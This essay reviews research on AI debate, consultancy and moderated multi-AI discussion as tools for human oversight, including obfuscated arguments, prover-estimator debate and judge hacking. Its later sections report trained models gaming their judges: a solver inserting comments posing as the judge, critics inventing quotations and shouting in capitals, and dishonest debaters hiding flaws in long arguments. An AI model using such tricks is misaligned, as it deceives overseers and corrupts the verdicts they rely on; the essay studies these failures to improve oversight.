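In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right after 84% of the consultancies in which the AI defended the truth, 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood, and 70% of debates. If the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time, and judges treated it the same way, they would do better with the consultant than with a debate. This may be why Kenton and colleagues' judges did better with a lone consultant on the hidden-article questions when the AI chose its own side. Debate makes most sense when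 the adviser is often wrong, or when accepting a few falsehoods would be worse than rejecting many truths.

Unaided answers are also easy to beat when the judge can't see the story, because almost any quotation will help. They are harder to beat when the judge already has all the information, and in that setting debate has rarely helped AI judges. The before-and-after comparisons with people are fairer than comparisons between groups, because each person is their own baseline, but they can't separate the effect of opposing arguments from the effect of reading something relevant.

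### Opposition or evidence?

Debate helped judges because of which passages they saw, not how much of the story they saw. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with debate even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. A dishonest consultant could quote at length and still leave out the line that would refute its case, while an opposing debater had good reason to quote that line.

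Replies between the debaters seem to have added little. Parrish and colleagues' judges gained nothing from rebuttals once they had quotations from both sides. Kenton and colleagues found that one-round debates, in which neither AI sees the other's argument before writing its own, worked as well as three-round debates. Khan and colleagues' AI judges became more accurate when the arguments were removed, leaving only the quotations, and less accurate when the quotations were removed instead, because a dishonest debater could then make things up. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, described earlier, also did best with evidence alone.

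*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate more directly with double consultancy, in which the judge reads one argument for each answer from consultants that aren't competing. A one-round debate looks the same to the judge, and before training, judges were equally accurate with both. After training, judges were more accurate with the models that had learned to win debates than with the consultants. Competition can therefore improve an argument even when nobody replies to it, perhaps because a debater learns to prepare for an opponent.

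Rebuttal may still help judges. Many of these results come from AI judges, which may be worse than people at following an exchange, and from AI debaters that were poor at answering each other. Michael and colleagues suggest that human debaters needed fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when a capable opponent doesn't challenge it. In about a fifth of the debates that their judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't responded properly to the other side. A good quotation could also settle most of the questions in these studies. In the debate about prime numbers, by contrast, the judge finds the error only because the challenger keeps replying until a single number is left.

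It would help to test people on a story they can't read, showing half of them a full debate and the other half only the quotations the two debaters picked. If both groups did equally well, overseers could ignore the arguments and read only the quotations. The AIs might not even need to be opponents, since cooperative methods such as Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution could also show the judge evidence for both answers.

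## Does steering a discussion add anything to watching it?

If judges do as well by reading quotations as by following an argument, a moderator may add little to a good transcript. Supporters of moderation would reply that asking for missing information improves the transcript. For example, a reader of the pilot's story might ask whether he had ever refused to land before, which neither AI had checked.

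No controlled study seems to have compared people who steer a discussion among several AIs with people who only watch the same AIs discuss the same questions. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from AI discussions with no moderator or with another AI as moderator.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether steering helps, and their 21 human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. This is slight evidence against steering, but moderators do more than ask questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed a debate with two AIs also barely improved, from 54% to 57%.

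Two other studies let people direct groups of AIs, but neither was designed to separate the effect of steering from that of watching. In *AgentPanel* (2026), 20 researchers posted their own scientific questions, returned later to read a panel of AIs' discussion, and could reply or ask more. They then rated the experience in a questionnaire. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), eight people received a list of mistakes a team of AIs had made and had 30 minutes to correct the team's behavior by editing the AIs' messages or settings. The experimenters mainly observed what kinds of edits people made.

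### Asking the AIs to find their own disagreement

Jiang and colleagues instructed the AIs themselves to use a mediator's techniques. In their method, disagreement resolution, two AIs first answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step they disagree about. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI then reads the transcript and gives the final answer. In the comparison debates, both AIs had to defend their first answers to the end.

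The researchers used multiple-choice questions from three very hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 on which one AI was right and the other wrong. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy for each pair of AIs:

| Who answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge, after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
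| Judge, after two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge, after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| The better of the two AIs, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points on average. But with GPT-4o and Claude, judges did slightly better when the AIs never interacted, and they would have done better still by always accepting Claude's answer.

The advantage also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the three judges by how well they did unaided. The weakest did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger ones did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. The researchers think a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to choose between two sophisticated arguments, whereas a stronger judge can learn from the conflict.

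I doubt that the weak judges verified much.

GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 discussions that ended in agreement. A judge who always accepts the agreed answer is right exactly as often as that answer is, so the judge's own ability hardly matters. That would explain why the method suits weak judges, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about oversight. Jiang and colleagues assume that the AIs are honest, and they leave it to future work to study a judge who takes an active part in the discussion. A human moderator could also ask two AIs to identify the crux of their disagreement, but nobody has tested whether the human would then judge better.

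### What goes wrong with nobody in charge

Long discussions among AIs can make a good answer worse. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "problem drift" and measures it by scoring the group's answer after every round. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each playing a different expert, discussed each problem for seven rounds. They nearly always first agreed within two rounds, so most of the discussion came after that.

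On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, 97 of 1,119 discussions ended with a worse answer than after the first round, and only 45 ended with a better one. Across the reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tasks, 7% to 21% of discussions drifted at some point. Discussions of writing tasks, such as summaries, drifted far more often, though usually through many small changes for the worse. Groups that drifted often failed to recover, and on translation only 9% recovered.

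Eight human experts read excerpts from 170 drifting discussions. The most common fault, found in 60 of them, was a lack of progress, with the AIs repeating themselves. The next most common was poor feedback, including too much criticism and too much agreement.

A moderator might correct these faults, so the researchers tried adding a fourth AI to give advice when a discussion drifted. In one test on MMLU-Pro, the advice cut the number of drifting discussions from 49 of 373 to about 40. Making the group redo the bad round instead cut it to about 36. With a weaker model, advice prevented 31% of the drift.

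But the researchers used the answer key to decide when to step in. When an AI had to detect drift without the key, only 15% of its alarms were correct, and it missed 43% of the cases. A moderator who acted on every alarm would interrupt five or six discussions that hadn't drifted for each one that had.

Groups of AIs also make poor use of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four different models discussed questions for four rounds and then voted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a team that always followed whichever member was right would have scored 47.5%, but the teams actually scored 28%, about 41% lower. On four other tests, the shortfall ranged from 6% to 20%.

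Telling the team which member was strongest on each question raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam to 36%, compared with 29% for the best single model. A moderator who knows which member to trust can therefore help a lot. But the researchers identified the strongest member from the models' actual results, which a non-expert overseer wouldn't have.

Sometimes even that information didn't help. In a classic exercise, teams imagine being stranded on the Moon and rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. The researchers made one AI in each team the expert by giving it the reasoning behind NASA's own ranking. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's alone when the other AIs didn't know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. In one discussion, the expert explained that the crew didn't need a portable heater because they were on the sunlit side and their spacesuits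 controlled the temperature. Another AI called these valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. These AIs were small and are now old, so stronger ones may defer more sensibly.

The same habit of compromise protected the teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, the others diluted its influence and the team did almost as well as before. A moderator who persuades a group to follow one member removes that protection, which is dangerous if the moderator picks the wrong member.

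### What a person can bring

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared discussions of medical exam questions with and without people. When leading models of the time talked in pairs, the weaker one improved from 71.9% to 78.0%, but the stronger one fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. When medical students talked with GPT-4 Turbo, both partners improved, and the partner who had started out better rose from 76.8% to 82.7%.

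The researchers explain this by what each partner knew and how sure they were. When the stronger model was unsure, the weaker model was no more accurate, so it had little to offer. The students were often more accurate than the stronger model in those cases. In one conversation, a student supplied a rule about prescribing to children, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected its answer.

This shows that a person can improve a discussion, but the students did it by contributing medical knowledge, which a non-expert moderator lacks. The students also chose which questions to discuss, and the experiments used different questions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

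A moderator with no knowledge to contribute could still make sure the AIs have different information. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that AIs working from the same material switched answers in only about 5% of turns, even when the group mixed different models or was told to disagree. It suggests giving them different information or tools instead, but doesn't test this. The reader of the pilot's story could assign each AI a different chapter and ask what it found.

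### Deciding when to stop

Counts from Hu and colleagues for 500 general-knowledge questions show why their trained moderator, which chose when to stop and what to answer, beat the untrained one:

| Moderator | A debater gave the right answer | Moderator still chose wrongly | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 385 | 77 | 308 |
| Trained | 351 | 15 | 336 |

The trained moderator stopped sooner, which may be why fewer of its debates produced the right answer. It made up for this by rarely passing over a right answer that did appear. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers used only its trained ability to decide when to stop, or only its trained ability to choose an answer.

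Hu and colleagues also had a model with 3 billion parameters moderate debaters with 8 billion, which is closer to the position of a non-expert overseer. Training raised the smaller model's score from 61.4% to 65.6% on the general-knowledge questions, and from 60.6% to 71.2% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. But its score on one set of competition mathematics problems fell from 26.5% to 22.9%. So a weaker moderator can learn to manage stronger debaters on some tasks, given hundreds of practice questions with known answers. The moderator did not ask the debaters anything, and the researchers name requests for counterexamples or verification as possible next steps.

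### Making someone responsible

Moderators can also assign responsibilities before a discussion begins. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes teams of AIs behave more safely. They asked either a single AI or a team to write a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

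The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and at least 27 of them had to be treated, at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 sent home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The AIs had to decide which goal to give up, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single AIs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two older models, the difference was five points or less.

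Having the AIs review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with only some models. Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager didn't work either.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what the whole system had to do to be safe and make one programmer responsible for achieving it, with permission to change anyone's code. Appointing that programmer without written requirements worked on three of the five models, while the written requirements alone helped modestly and inconsistently. The combination was also the most reliable remedy when teams built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

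Transcripts of the sepsis project suggest why reviewing wasn't enough. Programmers in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a problem they noticed outside their own part. Across the models, single AIs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was four points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news project.

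A human moderator could appoint a safety lead and ask for a written specification without understanding any code. Both steps happen at the start, so a person might take them and then only watch. But in these experiments AIs filled every role, including the lead, who needed the skill to find and repair faults. The experiments also measured how cautious the teams were, not whether their answers were true.

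### A moderator who doesn't know the answer

The best evidence that an ignorant moderator can help comes from an experiment that reversed the roles, with an LLM moderating people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw some facts about each candidate, and each person also had facts the others lacked. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

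In a random two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the conversation without knowing anything about the candidates' qualities. It summarised the discussion, prompted people who had gone quiet, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In each group, it wrote either to everyone together or to each member privately. Either way, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without the AI. When the AI addressed the whole group, people also revealed an average of 2.3 of their private facts about the right candidate, up from 1.7.

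Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement. Groups with the AI were more often unanimous, and a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. The people also wanted to find the right answer and together had all the facts they needed, neither of which a moderator can assume about AIs.

We also can't assume that a person would moderate as the AI did. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found that language models were more inclined than people to step into online discussions. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people who monitored a student's reasoning intervened later and less often than AIs did, and gave away less of the solution. Results from AI moderators may therefore be a poor guide to what human moderators would achieve.

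### What steering can cost

A moderator's questions can make the evidence more one-sided. Suppose six lines in the story bear on the pilot's motive, four suggesting infection and two suggesting greed. A moderator who suspects greed asks both AIs about the cargo, gets genuine quotations of the two lines about greed, and feels ready to decide. Without the moderator's questions, the AI arguing for infection would have used its turns to quote the other four. Recchia and colleagues observed confirmation bias in people checking an AI's answer, and the same bias could affect the questions people ask as well as how they interpret the replies.

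Moderators can also stop a discussion too early. In the debates between human experts described earlier, judges did this in a third of the cases they got wrong. Someone who has to read the whole discussion before deciding can't make this mistake, though they may have to read a lot of repetition.

The most tempting place to stop is when the AIs agree. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, about four in ten of the final answers were wrong even though nearly every discussion ended in agreement. For GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, it was about six in ten. The AIs' confidence gave little warning, because they were usually highly confident in the wrong answers they settled on. (These were questions on which the AIs had initially disagreed, so they were harder than average.)

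People may find such agreement hard to resist. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone else in a group gave the same wrong answer to an easy visual question, and participants went along with them in 37% of trials. The evidence is mixed on whether agreement among AIs has the same effect. A moderator can reduce the risk by recording each AI's answer before the discussion starts. If the AIs already agree before seeing each other's reasoning, that is better evidence that their answer is right than agreement they reach through discussion.

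### An experiment to isolate steering

Researchers could measure the effect of steering by giving the same AIs the same questions under three conditions, with people assigned at random. In the first, a person steers the discussion and then gives a verdict. In the second, a person watches the AIs discuss the question by themselves and then gives a verdict. In the third, no person is involved, and the AIs' final answer serves as the verdict.

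Comparing the second and third conditions would show what human judgement adds to the AIs' discussion, and comparing the first and second would show what steering adds. To keep the steering comparison fair, the watchers should have as much time as the moderators and about as much to read. Both groups should record a first answer before they see any discussion and be free to decline to answer at the end.

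Some discussions should include an AI instructed to defend a falsehood, and others should pair honest AIs that share a mistake, because a good question might expose the deliberate falsehood but not the shared mistake. The questions being discussed should include some where the person lacks skill and some where they only lack a text, since asking for a missing passage may be much easier than asking about a faulty step in a proof.

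The experiment would have to be fairly large. If watchers were right 70% of the time and moderators 80%, researchers would need about 290 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If moderators were right only 75% of the time, researchers would need about 1,250 in each group.

Another group could read the steered discussions without having taken part. If these readers did worse than the moderators, the benefit would come from asking one's own questions, and every overseer would have to do their own steering. If they did just as well, a few trained moderators could produce transcripts for many people to judge.

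## Do these methods survive stronger AIs and training against the judge?

Most of the experiments described so far used AIs that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Such an AI may occasionally mislead the judge, but training it to win the judge's approval would make misleading arguments more common whenever they work, because training reinforces whatever wins approval.

Suppose an AI answers a set of hard questions and gives its reasoning in 99% of its answers. Half of those answers are right. The judge approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 80% of the time. In the other 1% of answers, the AI skips the reasoning and says the result is well known. Only 30% of these answers are right, but the judge approves 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. An experiment on this AI would find the judge 79.6% accurate and give little cause for concern.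 But training on the judge's verdicts would favour skipping the reasoning, because the judge approves 80% of answers without it and only 60% of answers with it. Once the AI always skips it, the judge is right only 38% of the time.

A much stronger AI could also defeat a judge it wasn't trained against, by making arguments too long for anyone to check. Human debaters have already defeated human judges this way.

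### The flaw that stayed

In the OpenAI physics debates, people played the debaters as well as the judge. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever a dishonest debater found a reliable way to win, the team changed the rules to stop it and tried again. By the end of the project, they had made these changes, among others:

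| What the dishonest debater did | How the rules changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Used a vague term and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Made only true claims that were misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
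| Returned to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing what to debate next costs a little of the debater's score |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Debaters gain by overstating their certainty if the win goes to whoever gave the probability closer to the outcome. When a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will beat an honest one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater does worse on average, because they score about 0.02 points more than the honest one in each of those 98 cases but 5.3 points less in each of the other two.

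After all these changes, a dishonest debater could still win with what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a fatal mistake, without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either.

These arguments aren't hard to make. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat the process to defend the sub-claim. If the answer is wrong, they will eventually have plenty of false claims to build on, all of which sound like claims an honest debater would make.

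Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can prove that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger, apart from itself. One of those claims must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, but factorising the number is far beyond them. They can therefore say only that one of the claims is wrong, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the honest proof.

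Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half written out. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

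Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps if one false step can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are correct or that exactly one is false. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no mistake, confidence in the argument rises from 50% to only 50.3%, because a flawed argument would pass the same check 99% of the time. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check about 9,474 steps. If a false conclusion needed at least 100 false steps, 300 random checks would find one about 95% of the time.

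Barnes and Christiano therefore think debaters can establish a conclusion only if the argument for it is short enough to search for mistakes or would still hold with many mistakes in it. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert can be right to feel 90% confident but unable to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Much of the expert's knowledge comes from experience with similar problems, which may not help them find the mistake in an argument broken into small steps for laypeople.

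This greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. With unlimited computing power, debaters who can question copies of each other can settle any problem in NEXP. With realistic limits on computing power, Barnes and Christiano say, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA (roughly, those with a written proof that a fast program can check using random choices). The debaters could write out such a proof instead of debating.

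### Asking for the flaw

A moderator might ask each AI for the weakest step in the other's argument, but the honest AI would have to reply that it doesn't know. Questioning fresh copies of the dishonest AI wouldn't help either, because here the copies can all answer every question the same way.

An assistant that suspects a conclusion is wrong may also be unable to point to the flaw. Even without intending to deceive, it could produce a long analysis with a mistake that neither it nor the overseer can find. Barnes and Christiano expect amplification to have the same limit, since one wrong answer among the thousands that a person combines could spoil the result.

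Dishonest debaters also used obfuscated arguments in free conversation, so the strict rules don't cause the problem. Barnes and Christiano are less sure how much these arguments helped the debaters in that setting, because easier tricks were available.

### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol that lets the honest side win without finding the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question a person can answer.

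Suppose a false claim rests on 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but 99% is the right estimate for each one, given what the prover knows. A mistake that neither side can find therefore no longer helps the dishonest side.

The protocol is meant to guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. For true claims, this requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. An honest prover with 100 true sub-claims might face the same 99% estimates. If the estimator treats the sub-claims as independent, it can put the chance that all of them are true at only 37%. The prover would have to convince a person that one of the estimates should be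 100% instead of 99%, a difference too small for most people to judge. The protocol therefore blocks obfuscated arguments partly by ruling out some honest ones as well.

Supporting each sub-claim with several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument more stable. If three studies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if all three rely on the same faulty data, the majority is no more reliable than one study. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, examines this weakness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that asking the human judge questions can't establish whether the evidence is independent.

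UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points to another assumption, that the estimator has more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. It is also uncertain whether real models would play the game as intended. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on questions about long texts. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still describe their study as one of "incentive misalignment".

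### Choosing the judge's mistakes

Even if the debaters can always find the flaw, the judge has to recognise it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that even trained judges let irrelevant numbers influence their estimates and make mistakes in statistical reasoning. Asking several people or repeating the debate helps if these mistakes are random, but if judges make the same mistake every time, a debater can learn to exploit it, which researchers call judge hacking.

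Debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller questions are especially vulnerable to the judge's errors, because the debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. Even if the judge is right about 99% of these questions, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate to one of the other 1%. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win this way, and proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy.

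A dishonest debater might have 1,000 statements to steer a jury towards, with each juror wrong about 100 of them. If the jurors' errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 28 of the statements with three jurors, about three with seven, and probably none with 15. But if all the jurors are wrong about the same 100 statements, the debater can use any of them, however large the jury is. Shared errors would be consistent with Carro and colleagues' finding that panels of identical AI judges didn't reliably improve when they grew from three members to seven. However, the debaters in that study were assigned their statements, so they couldn't search for ones that would fool a particular panel.

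Irving's idea, described in a post for UK AISI, is to change the rules so that a claim can't win if it depends on a few human answers. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. The challenger may mark up to 1% of all questions. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, the challenger can replace that answer with its own. If both sides play perfectly, the claimant can win only if its argument would still hold if the answers to any 1% of the questions were wrong.

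If there are 10,000 questions, the challenger can mark 100. An argument that rests on a single answer will lose, even if the claim is true. An argument that needs a majority of 300 answers will survive if all 300 support it, because at least 200 will remain. Nobody could list all the marked questions for a real debate, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Random tests would show whether it was marking too many. But the copy might have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

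It is also unclear which questions the 1% should refer to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter and wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters would steer them towards. Researchers could count only the questions that come up in debates, but would then need to know how often people get those right, usually without an answer key. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time.

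### Training the debaters

Researchers have trained AIs to win debates, but with AI rather than human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the 2024 study described earlier, was the first to find a clear benefit. An earlier attempt had not made judges significantly more accurate. In the 2024 study, the debaters argued about stories hidden from the judge and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The study could therefore show that trained debaters helped the judge, but not that debate had taught an AI to give better answers.

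Testing that requires letting the AI choose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. In ordinary training with AI feedback, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the remaining share of the votes. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

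Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments written as if they came from the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the answer key for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers included several attempts at each problem, which makes the evidence for this small difference look stronger than it is. They consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer with no answer key can't tell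 when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

But this result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

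The critic didn't become honest either. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded anything, because it got a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about wording. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. In one early attempt, it gave itself away by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The same pressure that changed the critic soon taught the solver to ignore this instruction.

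Similar training by Wells and others (2026) had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers to mathematics problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Training can therefore make the answers more accurate while making the verdicts less reliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but not to an overseer who relies on the verdicts.

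Kenton and colleagues think the other team's problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so the researchers restricted how much it could reason. The two studies also used different models, which makes it hard to tell why debate protected one judge better than the other.

A weaker judge was easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and putting its accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference. This suggests that rebuttals can matter when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to exploit it, even though they seemed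 to add little in the experiments on fixed models. The replies weren't reassuring, though, since the solver also turned to capital letters and accusations.

Two simpler remedies led to faster judge hacking. One showed the judge a pair of solutions to compare. The other made the solver set out its work in short, numbered steps, which should have made the work easier to check.

Tricks that fool the judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, a model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. A model trained on the judge's approval lost less of its reward. This is probably because the same trick works on almost any problem, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it everywhere.

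In another experiment, they used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind. Either way, an honest AI that knows the answer can still fail to convince the overseer.

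### A critic worth listening to

How much a critic helps depends partly on how the judge uses the criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. They measured whether a weak judge's verdicts would make good rewards for a stronger model, but didn't train the models. A solver proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it.

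The judges' score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. With three of the pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard from a critic as well as the solver. With the other two, adding a critic made no clear difference. In the three pairs where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

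In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, where judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's input. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic, at least on problems with known answers.

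So a gap in ability between critic and judge can be useful, as long as the judge can still check what the critic says. Engels and others (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, studied what happens as the gap between overseer and AI grows. They compared four contests between AI models: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four contests it became less likely to succeed as the overseen AI grew stronger.

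They measured the gap in Elo points, a rating system from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by more if the result was unexpected. If one player is rated *D* points above another, and we ignore draws, the stronger player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With equal ratings, this is 50%. A lead of 200 points raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%.

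Engels and others studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Whether this helps depends on how much the rules favour the overseer. Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, and the AI is rated 400 points above the overseer. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, each step is more likely to succeed, but all four must, which happens only 52% of the time. If the gap grows to 800 points, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, and even the best chain of evenly spaced models succeeds only about a third of the time.
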